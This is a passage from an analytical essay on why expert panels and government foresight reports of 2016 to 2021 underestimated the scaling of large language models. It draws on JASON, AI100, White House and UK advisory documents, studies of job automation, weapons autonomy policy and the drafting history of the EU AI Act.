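Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times as much computing power, the loss would be 1.24, or 28% lower. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had already halved GPT-2's loss, but this comparison mixes two kinds of logarithm. In the natural logarithms that the formula uses, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had cut it by about a quarter. A thousandfold increase in computing power would therefore reduce the loss by roughly the same proportion as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did. Branwen did not know what a model would be able to do after such a reduction, and knew of nobody who did.

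Branwen estimated that GPT-3 cost around 5 million dollars to train and that a model with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps 10 to 100 million. Governments could easily afford these sums, though they would be large for a university department.

Another projection from 2020, posted on an online forum, extrapolated GPT-3's benchmark scores to hypothetical larger models to estimate when such models would be good enough for paid work. A language researcher replied with objections that officials could also have made. A human-level score may mean little on a test where human markers disagree about the answers. Benchmarks also leave out much of what a job involves. A journalist, for example, has to decide what is news, win the trust of sources and answer for mistakes.

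Companies were as divided as the forecasters. By Branwen's account, OpenAI was betting on scale, which most of its rivals thought foolish, and it created a for-profit arm to raise the money. DeepMind also believed in scale, but only after researchers had found the right algorithm for each component of intelligence, which might take another decade or two. Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, preferred work that could soon go into products. DeepMind and Google Brain both had the staff, computers and budgets to build something like GPT-3 first, but they did not build it. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, Branwen could find no comparable model even a tenth of its size.

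This is an outsider's reading of the companies' motives, but anyone could see that there were no rival models. Their absence matters here because DeepMind and Google Brain had none of the handicaps of a government office. OpenAI's investment doesn't prove that its leaders were sure of the outcome, either. Branwen points out that a small laboratory that could never beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach had little to lose. Such a bet can make sense even when the chance of success is well below 50 percent.

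### A doubter who had read the evidence

Most people who dismissed scaling in 2020 and 2021 did not engage with the numbers. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, did. The post dates from July 2021, though it went online that November, and it breaks the enthusiasts' case into four claims:

1. More data and computing power will keep lowering the loss.
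2. The loss may go on falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Each affordable step down in loss makes the model noticeably smarter.

The first three claims can all be true while the fourth is false. If the abilities people care about appear only with the last small reductions in loss, reaching them might take a hundred more tenfold increases in computing power, and the trend would be no help in predicting the next decade. Enthusiasts supported the fourth claim by arguing that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nost attacked this evidence. Researchers mostly used few-shot learning to test GPT-3. A better score could mean that the larger model was better at the task, or only that it was better at guessing which task was intended. On most tests in the GPT-3 paper, the model did about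 as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been retrained for each task. Either the tests failed to measure most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added little.

This was a good argument that identified a real gap in the evidence, but the forecast that came with it has held up less well. In the post, nost expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, stay weak at abstract reasoning, and not be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. Language models have since solved long-open problems in mathematics, though not through size alone. By the time the post appeared, nost had already withdrawn part of it after coming across a paper from that March that tested GPT models more fairly.

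In essays that officials could have read in 2021, Branwen and nost agreed that the loss would keep falling and that the effects would be large. They disagreed about whether the result would be a better tool or something closer to a mind. Either view would have justified a page in a report that looked ahead to 2040.

### Hindsight and the choice of prophets

Hindsight bias makes events seem more predictable after they happen than they were, so a reader of Branwen's essay today could easily conclude that anyone could have foreseen what followed. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who have learned how something turned out overstate the probability they would have given it beforehand, and are mostly unaware of doing so.

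Dated documents are the best protection against hindsight, but even they need care. *The Scaling Hypothesis* is a web page that its author, Branwen, has kept editing, adding at least one remark in October 2025. The parts clearly written in 2020 are less triumphant than the essay's reputation suggests. Branwen admits expecting a somewhat smaller model than GPT-3 and suspecting, from other large models, that the scaling curves were starting to bend. Branwen also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race or change many organizations' approach to research. DeepMind published Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, in December 2021.

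Selection bias also makes it hard to judge the forecasters who were right. Suppose that in 2020, 300 confident writers each picked one of 30 technologies at random as the next big thing. About ten would have picked language models, and only those ten would be famous for their forecasts today. Judging whether a successful forecaster had a method therefore also requires the record of people who reasoned the same way and were wrong. Branwen writes that in 2010 everyone who truly believed in deep learning (the use of large neural networks) would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room. Many other ideas no doubt had equally small followings, and an official had no obvious way of telling which group to listen to.

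By 2020, Branwen had more evidence to draw on than the 290 had. The case for scaling rested on a published formula that anyone could check, and GPT-3 had just passed a test that might have refuted it. This evidence does not show that a sensible person in 2020 should have given the scaling hypothesis a probability of 90%, or even 50%.

### How much is left for government to explain

Much of the error was common to forecasters inside and outside government. Academics, paid forecasters and two of the best-funded laboratories in the world also failed to predict the pace of progress, so clearance rules and civil service pay are not needed to explain that failure. If *Global Trends 2040* had used a forecast from a typical machine learning researcher, that forecast would probably have been too low.

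By late 2019, researchers had brought forward their forecasts for machine writing by decades, yet the government outlooks published afterwards did not mention language models. That omission is harder to excuse. The comparison is slightly generous to the researchers, though, because they were asked directly about essays and novels, and nobody knows how many would have raised the subject unprompted in a general report about the future. Branwen complained that researchers paid remarkably little attention to GPT-3 when it came out.

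The clearest difference is in how official authors treated minority opinion. A median hides the views at either end, and foresight, unlike a survey, exists partly to examine them. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2025. That figure had been public for almost four years when *Global Trends 2040* appeared. A one-in-ten chance of such a large change within five years of the report's publication deserved more than the note about AGI on the National Intelligence Council's chart. An explanation specific to government therefore has to show why official authors kept to the middle of expert opinion and left out the extremes.

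## Expert panels drawn from academic computer science

Governments may have kept to the middle of expert opinion because they took advice from senior academics. On this explanation, it was sensible to ask people who knew the field, but most of them had built their reputations on other methods and did not work closely with the companies that trained large models.

Ministries seeking an AI adviser tend to look for a professorship and a long publication record, which are easy to check and defend. Anyone with such a record in 2016 had probably built most of it before 2012, when neural networks were still unfashionable. Professors also had little access to large training runs. A run like GPT-3's cost millions of dollars and took place inside a company, so they generally learned about it from the published paper, like everyone else.

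The panel then has to agree on a text, which can keep a minority view out of the report even if the panel is good. Suppose one in ten researchers holds a view, and a government picks 17 researchers at random. The chance that at least one member holds the view is 83%, so somebody will probably raise it. The chance that a majority holds it is about one in 90,000. If the panel publishes only what most members accept, the view will almost never appear in print.

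### The JASON study for the Pentagon

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) comes closest to this pattern. The Pentagon's research and engineering office wanted JASON to explain recent advances in AI, assess whether they brought AGI nearer, and advise on what basic research to fund. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, JASON's own scientists researched and wrote the study. They heard speakers on three days in June and July 2016, and described the briefings as "largely from the academic community".

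An appendix to the JASON study lists 17 speakers. Nine came from universities, seven from government and one, Peter Norvig of Google, from a company. Only one talk's title mentioned deep learning, and none mentioned language. Two speakers presented routes to general intelligence through "software social organisms" and "cognitive architecture", an older tradition in which researchers design the components of a mind themselves. JASON thanked David Han, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, for arranging the briefings, so it did not put the programme together alone.

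The Pentagon also leaned towards the older tradition in its written questions. It described general intelligence as acquiring knowledge, representing it, reasoning with it and communicating, and asked whether researchers had made the necessary breakthroughs in areas such as "tools for knowledge engineering". That wording did not easily cover a system that picks up knowledge as a by-product of predicting text. JASON answered "Generally speaking, no", because AI was still advancing one domain at a time.

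In its best-known passage, JASON called the beliefs of deep learning's supporters a "dogma". It said these supporters used deep networks at scale, represented everything as plain numbers, trained on enormous datasets with few built-in assumptions, and accepted a good approximate answer without asking much about how the network reached it. An engineer who followed the dogma would not program the laws of aerodynamics into an autopilot, but would expect the network to discover them more efficiently on its own, given enough data.

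JASON's description fits the recipe that later produced GPT-3 remarkably well. JASON also acknowledged that the principles often led to unexpectedly powerful successes. But the group expected the more dogmatic parts to "gradually lose currency" and deep networks to become components of hybrid systems, which combine them with other techniques. AlphaGo, which had just beaten a Go champion, was a good example because it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. Present-day coding agents are arguably hybrids too, since they run ordinary software as they work. JASON's mistake was to treat hybrids as the likely next step and pay little attention to how far the recipe might go on its own.

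JASON listed several areas that it thought were not about to leap forward, among them rule-based systems, computation on complex symbolic representations and "biomimetic cognitive systems", though it warned readers that the list was open to lively argument. Some of its speakers had come to present approaches close to those on the list, so the part of the explanation based on advisers' loyalty to the methods of their youth does not fit this case very well.

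### Scaling in JASON's own pages

JASON twice came close to the evidence on scaling. In a tutorial on neural networks, it explained how to train a language model to predict the next word. After several words, the network's internal state represents everything it has read, and a developer can use that state to translate the sentence or answer questions about it. But in its findings, JASON wrote that deep networks depended on "large, labeled training sets of data", apart from a few special cases. If JASON had connected the two passages, it would have seen that the shortage of labelled data it worried about hardly applied to language, because language models need no labelled text.

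The pages on hardware came closer still to the scaling law for language models, which appeared three years later. JASON described a "triad of network scaling", in which the training set, the network and the computing power must all grow together for accuracy to improve. If the network and the dataset both double in size, training takes four times as long. JASON stated that larger networks and larger training sets gave better accuracy, and that available computing power limited both. It had noticed the relationship but had no formula for how much accuracy improved with scale.

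It also had reasons not to extrapolate. Its evidence came mainly from image recognition, where size had not obviously been the decisive factor:

| Network | Year | Parameters | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 61 million | 1.5 billion |
| VGG16 | 2013 | 140 million | 31 billion |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 7 million | 3.2 billion |
| ResNet | 2015 | 60 million | 22 billion |

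ResNet had about as many parameters as AlexNet but a much lower error rate. It used about fifteen times as many operations, which suggests that computing power mattered, but GoogLeNet had beaten VGG16 with about a tenth of the computation. A reader of this table could reasonably conclude that clever design accounted for most of the improvement.

JASON was also pessimistic about chips. It expected each new generation to improve energy efficiency by about 20%, compared with 180% in earlier decades, so it looked to better designs for most future gains. Typical networks of the time were small enough to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors, and JASON estimated that training took between 10^18 and 10^21 calculations. Less than three and a half years later, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 calculations, some 300 times the top of that range. Companies reached this scale largely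 by using far more chips for a single run. JASON had some evidence that this might be possible, because it cited a report from Baidu that training speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, up to 128.

A short passage on "attention networks" shows how much the focus on images mattered. JASON used the term for a way of saving computation on images, in which a simple network finds the promising regions and a more complex one examines only those. In June 2017, five months after the study came out, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. In a transformer, attention determines how much each word in a text should draw on the others. JASON could not have known about the transformer, but translation researchers had been using attention in roughly this sense since 2014.

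The best support for the academic-panel explanation is JASON's formal finding that cutting-edge research could increasingly "be performed only by large organizations" with large datasets and many graphics processors. Yet only one person on JASON's list of speakers came from such an organization. It is less clear that inviting more would have changed the result, because OpenAI was about six months old at the time of the briefings and its first GPT model was two years away.

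### How JASON judged general intelligence

JASON saw a revolution in deep learning but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution" in AGI, and advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI spending modest. It argued partly from history. A 1997 *New York Times* article had predicted that a computer able to beat a Go champion would show AI becoming as good as human intelligence. JASON pointed out that AlphaGo won in 2016 without any breakthrough in general machine cognition, just as computers had earlier won at chess with a fast search algorithm.

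People had repeatedly claimed that a task would require real understanding, and fairly simple methods with much more computing power had repeatedly done it anyway. JASON called this a recurring theme in AI, but took it to mean that such victories reveal little about general intelligence. The same history was equally a reason to ask which other tasks could be done this way, and JASON considered one in a passage about a photograph of an accordion player. It wrote that no machine of the time could say whether a passer-by would put money in the player's bag, but that a large enough dataset of human behaviour might make this possible.

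JASON's treatment of dissent fits the explanation better. In January 2015, many scientists had signed an open letter about the benefits and pitfalls of AI. The Pentagon, in its questions, described the signatories as "leading AI researchers and scientists from other disciplines". JASON's introduction named Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and Elon Musk, a businessman, but none of the AI researchers who had signed. It reported that most computer scientists considered the claimed existential threats "at best uninformed". Yet Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who was already well known for taking such dangers seriously, had spoken to JASON on "Prospects for General Intelligence". The dispute was more about danger than about the pace of progress, but the final text presented a minority position within the field as a view held by outsiders.

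### Stanford's panel as a shared source

To support its view of AGI, JASON quoted *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), a report by another panel. That 17-member panel had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought machines with long-term goals of their own unlikely in the near future. The report was the first from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that plans to assess the field about every five years for a century. JASON called it "a consensus effort by a broad set of prominent AI researchers" and cited it again for the view that deep learning had displaced most older approaches.

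Peter Stone chaired the panel, and Barbara Grosz chaired the committee that set it up. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes how the panel worked. Its members came from universities, company laboratories and industry, with a few scholars of law, politics and economics. Public interest in AI was growing so fast that the organizers shortened their schedule, and they conceded that this left the panel less varied than they wanted. Members chose the topics in online meetings, drafted their sections in a single day at a conference, and then revised them. They limited the study to eight areas of life in North American cities, such as transport and healthcare, over the following 15 years.

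The panel gave little weight to positions it considered "excessively optimistic or pessimistic". Grosz and Stone explain that it wanted a balanced and sober assessment at a time when the popular press was full of extreme predictions. That aim was reasonable for a report to the general public, but judging a position excessive requires already having a forecast in mind, so the rule favored whatever the panel believed at the start. A government that wanted to know how wrong the central view might be would have needed the opinions the panel discounted.

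The panel's central view was that AI is a collection of specialized systems, and that each application takes years of focused research and "a careful, unique construction". In 2018 Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI science fiction, and argued that driving a car and folding laundry require very different algorithms. They were right about the methods of the day, but less than two years later GPT-3's few-shot learning meant that language tasks no longer each needed a specially built system.

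Grosz and Stone say that the Stanford report helped shape a series of White House workshops and the resulting reports. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) later referred readers to AI100 for a thorough review of the state of the art. That review predated the transformer, and GPT-2 had been public for six months by the time the roadmap appeared.

Memberships also overlapped within the small circle of senior advisers. William Press, one of the 17 authors, had belonged to JASON since 1977 and had once chaired it. He was also vice chair of the president's council of science advisers from 2010 to 2017, according to his curriculum vitae (Press 2025). JASON did not name its study's authors, so it is unclear whether Press worked on it.

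A shared source matters because officials gain confidence when separate panels agree. Suppose an official starts with even odds that AGI is far away, and each panel is three times as likely to call it distant if it is than if it isn't. Two independent panels that both call it distant bring the odds to nine to one, or 90%. If the second only repeats the first, the odds stay at three to one, or 75%. JASON did more than repeat AI100, since it heard its own speakers before the Stanford report came out that September. It had probably formed its view before it found the quotation. Still, the two judgments were less independent than they would have looked to someone at the Pentagon who read both.

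### The British dispute

In Britain, the same explanation came up as an accusation. In *A New National Purpose* (2023), former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague claimed that the government's advisory bodies had noticed neither transformers nor large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They singled out the AI Council, a committee that advised the government, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. More than a dozen research universities back the institute and a public research council funds it, as Times Higher Education noted at the time.

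Blair and Hague argued that Britain's senior experts were often not at the cutting edge because neural networks had been out of favour until about 2012, especially in Britain. Frontier companies held most of the knowledge of the latest systems. Blair and Hague compared the situation to biology in the 1950s, when molecular biology displaced biochemical approaches to understanding life and made an earlier generation's expertise less relevant. They concluded that the government should stop relying solely on senior professors from the top universities.

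A memo from one of the accused bodies contradicts a literal reading of the claim about timing. The AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022) is a draft from December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It cites GPT-3 as evidence that capabilities were accelerating and does not mention ChatGPT. It also refers to consultations with public bodies and companies by a Turing Institute programme on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-3), and to a meeting planned for January with a new government research agency. Consultations like these take time to organize, so some people at both institutions had almost certainly been working on language models before ChatGPT made the news.

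The memo is also good foresight. The council wrote that language model performance would probably accelerate significantly in the coming years. It expected new threats within two to five years, such as models that scan software for weaknesses and write code to exploit them. It asked the government to look into building a national capability, with a large computing resource and more trained researchers. The council thus carried out all four steps by noticing the development, extrapolating it, weighing the consequences and giving advice.

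But all this came two and a half years after GPT-3, and the council itself wrote that the UK was "currently behind". The memo was a draft, so it does not show that any minister received the advice. Because it dates from the end of 2022, it also does not show what the council was telling the government in 2020 or 2021, when early advice would have been most useful. Blair and Hague have stronger evidence in the published strategies. They say that the latest ones from the Turing Institute, the University of Cambridge and the government made little or no mention of language models or AGI. Since one of those three was the government's own, professors were not solely to blame.

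The memo directly supports one part of the academic explanation. The council wrote that academics lacked access to the computing power of the technology giants. It added that language models needed a critical mass of money and expertise in one place, whereas other AI methods called for distributing capability more widely. An institute that serves more than a dozen universities has an obvious reason to spread its money. Even if its researchers had believed in scaling in 2020, they would have struggled to act on it.

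Blair and Hague were also arguing for the government to dissolve the AI Council, wind down the Turing Institute's AI work and move the money to Sentinel, a new national laboratory they proposed. Saying that the existing advisers had failed helped them make that case. They published their argument in June 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, when the importance of language models was obvious.

Parts of the report suggest that British academics were not alone in underestimating the scaling of large language models. The report notes that the speed of progress surprised even some of AI's pioneers, and that a few years earlier the consensus had expected creative work to be among the last kinds to be automated. It cites Mila, a publicly funded institute in Montreal under the researcher Yoshua Bengio, as proof that public laboratories can do first-rate AI research. Bengio is a professor, as were most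 of the small group that, by the report's account, kept working on neural networks while the method was unfashionable. The division that mattered was between schools of thought, and universities had people on both sides of it.

More advice from companies would have brought conflicts of interest, a problem Blair and Hague acknowledge indirectly when they ask for public expertise without them. In 2020 OpenAI had the best evidence that scaling worked, but it also had a commercial interest in saying so. An official who heard from its staff that larger models would transform the economy would have had good reason to discount the claim.

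### What company experts told the White House

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) drew on company experts and still put general AI "at least decades" away, which suggests that the trouble was not that governments listened to professors instead of companies. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US government departments, and followed five public workshops and a call for evidence that received 161 responses. It attributed its forecast to the consensus of private-sector experts, with which the council's technology committee agreed. A covering letter said that broadly human-level machine intelligence was very unlikely within 20 years.

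This is the strongest evidence against blaming academia, but the council named no company, survey or witness as the source of the consensus. It also reported in a note to the sentence that experts' expected dates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. 2030 was 14 years away when the council published, so at least some experts disagreed with the consensus.

Later in the same report, the council cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036, because an estimate would hardly rise from very unlikely to even odds in four years without a particular reason to expect a breakthrough in that period. Officials had both the range and the survey, but they smoothed over the disagreement themselves by giving only the more conservative judgment in the letter.

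To support its view that general AI was decades away, the council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had placed general AI about 20 years ahead, and another review that found technology forecasts of more than ten years were rarely better than a coin toss. It also noted that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would win at chess within a decade, when it actually took 40 years. The council treated this record as a reason to distrust early dates, but did not apply it to confident claims that nothing would happen for decades, which it undermines equally.

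The same consultation produced some excellent advice when officials asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting closer. Some would look for a single system that could handle a widening range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that could do all ordinary housework. Others expected one method to take over applications that had previously needed several. A third group named specific technical problems, chiefly transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one task to others. The council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then needs much less training to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

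GPT-3 met much of this list in May 2020, since one model, trained by one method, could translate, answer questions and write passable prose. The council had recommended that a subcommittee watch for such milestones and report regularly to senior leaders, and that companies tell the government when one was near. The researchers who supplied the list were not the ones who stopped using it, and an official who still had it in June 2020 would have had reason to alert senior leaders, regardless of when the experts of 2016 had expected the milestones to be reached.

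### Academia or the whole field

The cautious view of AGI persisted after these panels. In November 2019, the Congressional Research Service told members of the US Congress in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* that experts generally agreed general AI was many decades away. The four official and semi-official judgments differ much less than the groups that made them.

| Document | Whose views it drew on | Judgment on general AI |
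|---|---|---|
| Stone and colleagues, September 2016 | 17 panel members from universities and industry | Machines with their own long-term goals unlikely in the near future |
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Workshops, 161 responses and private-sector experts | At least decades away |
| JASON, January 2017 | 17 speakers, one from a company | No sign of a revolution |
| Congressional Research Service, November 2019 | Experts in general | Many decades away |

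The panels' error mostly reflected the consensus of the wider field. Surveys of researchers produced similar dates, and DeepMind and Google Brain did not build GPT-3 either. If the Pentagon had replaced half of JASON's academic speakers with people from large technology companies in 2016, it would probably have received much the same forecast, perhaps with more about products. Company executives did take part in later official work, and several sat on the US National Security Commission on AI.

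Academic panels probably did more harm to forecasts about language models than to forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Everyone was guessing about AGI in 2040, whereas a few people in companies had measured the effect of scaling and published much of what they found. The choice of speakers therefore mattered more each year, as the experiments grew too expensive for universities. But timing weakens this explanation, because AI100 and JASON finished their work before anyone had a scaling law to tell them about, and the official reports published in 2021, when the evidence was public, did not rely on such panels. The National Intelligence Council, for example, had consulted well beyond the universities.

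The way panels reported their findings did more lasting damage than their membership. AI100 set aside the views it found extreme, JASON quoted AI100, and the White House turned a range that began in 2030 into a consensus of "at least decades". A reader of any of these reports in 2020 would have learned what most experts believed, but not how many disagreed or what result would prove the majority wrong. The exception was the White House's list of milestones, which required asking the researchers only one extra question.

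## AI framed as job automation and military autonomy

In the 2010s, officials repeatedly asked expert panels which jobs machines would take and whether weapons would choose their own targets. Both questions were reasonable, but neither clearly covered a system that predicts text and can therefore do many different tasks. On this explanation, officials underweighted scaling because they had already decided what AI was for and what to measure about it.

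### How a frame leaves something out

A frame is the question an organization asks about a subject. A labour ministry that wants to know how many jobs are at risk, for example, might sort occupations into vulnerable and safe by traits such as routine work or manual skill. Its staff would then collect numbers that bear on those traits, like robot sales or sensor prices. A preprint showing that a network's prediction error falls by 5% whenever its size doubles is not about any occupation, so they would leave it out without anyone having to reject it. A defence ministry that sorts machines by how much control a person keeps would have equally little use for it.

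An analyst may still read the preprint and find it interesting. So if framing matters, some documents should mention progress in machine writing or coding but leave it out of their conclusions, as two influential studies of automation do.

### The 47% figure

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations that computers could potentially take over, perhaps within a decade or two. It scored 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs.

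They first worked with a group of machine learning researchers to mark 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing only those they felt sure about. An occupation counted as automatable if, given enough data, someone could specify all its tasks precisely enough for the computer-controlled equipment of the day to perform them. Paralegals, cashiers and taxi drivers were marked as automatable, while lawyers and fashion designers were not.

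They then described every occupation with nine ratings from O\*NET, an occupational database developed for the US Department of Labor. The ratings stood for three obstacles to automation:

| Obstacle | Ratings used |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

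A statistical classifier learned from the 70 marked occupations how the ratings related to the marks, then gave all 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations above 70% counted as high risk and held 47% of jobs. Another 19% of jobs were in occupations with a probability between 30% and 70%, and 33% were in occupations below 30%.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier 100 times, each time training it on half of the marked occupations and testing it on the other half. It ranked an occupation marked automatable above one marked safe about 89% of the time. This showed good agreement with the researchers' own marks, but nobody could yet compare the scores with actual automation. Some scores also differed from the marks. Surveyors, marked automatable, received a 38% probability of automation, while waiters, marked safe, received 94%.

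"The Future of Employment" (2013) argued that creativity was hard to automate because programmers could not state what people value clearly enough to write it into a program, although producing something new was easy. A machine that made subtle jokes would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's. On social skills, the paper considered conversation reduced to pure text, the case closest to a language model, and noted that chat programs kept failing to pass as human in an annual contest. Programs would need the large amount of common sense that people have but find hard to articulate. Both arguments assume that somebody has to write the knowledge down for the machine. A language model instead picks up much of it from text that people wrote for other reasons, though in 2013 there was little evidence that this would work.

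Frey and Osborne anticipated that algorithms might eventually learn from large collections of code to write programs to a specification, and would probably come to outperform human programmers. Yet their ranking gives developers of application software a 4.2% chance of automation. The calculation could not reflect their view of programming because it used only nine ratings of each occupation and the 70 occupations they had marked as automatable or not, none of which was a programming job.

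In 2025, Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft analysed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot and worked out which occupations' tasks overlapped most with what the chatbot did. They published the 40 occupations with the most overlap and the 40 with the least. Some of the differences from 2013 are large:

| Occupation | Probability of automation, Frey and Osborne | Overlap with chatbot use, 2025 |
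|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | Among the 40 highest |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | Among the 40 highest |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | Among the 40 highest |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | Among the 40 highest |
| Dishwashers | 77% | Among the 40 lowest |
| Roofers | 90% | Among the 40 lowest |
| Dredge operators | 92% | Among the 40 lowest |

These rows show the largest differences between the two studies. Technical writers and telephone operators scored high in both, so the 2013 method did flag some office work that relies on language. The studies also measured different things, since a chatbot can help a writer without taking over the whole job.

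Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford, reported in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, including software development and customer service, relative to the least exposed. Other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring, may account for part of the decline. The records also provide little evidence about the effects of coding agents, which became reliable only later.

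### A reply from inside the frame

Other economists soon challenged the 47% estimate. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) estimated that only 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 OECD countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. They argued that many occupations labelled high-risk still contain a substantial share of tasks that are hard to automate. A bookkeeper, for instance, may spend half the week talking to clients. Arntz and colleagues therefore related Frey and Osborne's judgments to the tasks that individual workers said they did, instead of treating each occupation as a single block.

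This was an improvement, and it cut the headline estimate from 47% to 9%. But the two teams disagreed about what jobs consist of, and hardly at all about how fast machines were improving. An official who saw both estimates could easily have taken the range between them for the full uncertainty, although neither allowed for machines that kept getting better at writing.

The White House used this same range. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) came out two months after the October report on AI, and its team included staff from the Council of Economic Advisers and four other offices. The economists sorted Frey and Osborne's results by pay. Of the jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 83% would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31% of those paying $20 to $40 and 4% of those paying over $40. They concluded that automation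 threatened low-paid workers most.

The economists covered drivers in the most detail, estimating that self-driving vehicles would threaten or substantially change between 2.2 and 3.1 million jobs. They gave separate weights to six types of driver. They considered 80% to 100% of heavy truck drivers' jobs to be at risk, compared with 30% to 40% of school bus drivers' jobs, because someone would still have to look after the children.

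The Executive Office of the President mentioned machine writing in only two words, "basic writing", in a box on the possible end of work. It listed this with translation and music among the tasks at which AI was becoming more capable, and suggested that human advantages would probably erode over time. It described a drastic fall in the need for workers as a speculative scenario. In the main text, it wrote that AI could not replicate creativity or human judgment, and it expected jobs that needed creativity to thrive. Like Frey and Osborne's remark on code, the observation about writing had no effect on the estimates.

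No scaling evidence existed when either document was written, so neither underweighted it. The harm came later, when other authors kept reusing the numbers. For example, Gaub's European outlook still presented the 47% estimate two months after GPT-2 was announced.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets a person has selected. The directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials review weapons that went beyond certain approved uses.

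The directive expressly excluded unarmed drones and autonomous systems for operations in cyberspace. That was a sensible limit for a rule about weapons, but it meant that the government's best-known policy on military autonomy did not cover software that wrote malicious code or summarized intelligence for a commander.

Governments defined the problem similarly in international talks on autonomous weapons. They began meeting in Geneva in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017, and in 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Diplomats argued about how much control a person must keep and who is responsible for an unlawful killing. They could debate these questions for years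 without estimating how capable AI would become.

The frame also appeared in general work on AI. In its October 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council recommended a single government-wide policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

There is little evidence that this framing kept language models out of foresight. No public document shows an analyst excluding GPT-3 because it was not a weapon. Reding and Eaton wrote their report for a military alliance and still anticipated several uses of language models, which counts against the idea.

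### A law sorted by intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act is better documented, because each change to the draft has a date and a text. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) appeared on 21 April, eleven months after GPT-3. According to the European Parliament's summary, it set rules in proportion to risk and offered a "single future-proof definition of AI". Risk depended largely on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider designed it for. High-risk uses included law enforcement, border control and helping judges interpret the law. Software for ranking job applicants fit this scheme, but a model that could also write poems and translate contracts had no clear place in it.

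The rules on artificial content had a narrower gap. Article 1 of the draft, which the Council of the EU reproduced for member states to comment on, covered systems that generate or manipulate "image, audio or video content" but did not mention text. The European Audiovisual Observatory described the deep-fake rule in Article 52 as applying to the same three kinds of content. The Commission did include systems that interact with people, so a chatbot would have had to make clear that it was a machine.

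Member states began to repair the scheme that November, and the repairs went on for years:

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft, Article 52a | Outside the Act until someone gives the system a covered purpose |
| May 2022 | French draft, Articles 4a to 4c | Some duties if the system may serve a high-risk use |
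| December 2022 | Common position of the member states | Duties left for the Commission to define later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for general-purpose and generative models |
| August 2024 | Final Act enters into force | A separate chapter for general-purpose models |

Slovenia made the first change while it held the Council's rotating six-month presidency. The Council of the EU (2021) explained in a progress report of 22 November that companies might build a general-purpose system into another product when the system's original provider had little or no influence over whether that product complied. Slovenia proposed holding responsible whoever gave the system a specific purpose. The accompanying recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces, stated that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having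 an intended purpose" under the Act. It listed question answering, translation, speech recognition and video generation among the functions of such systems.

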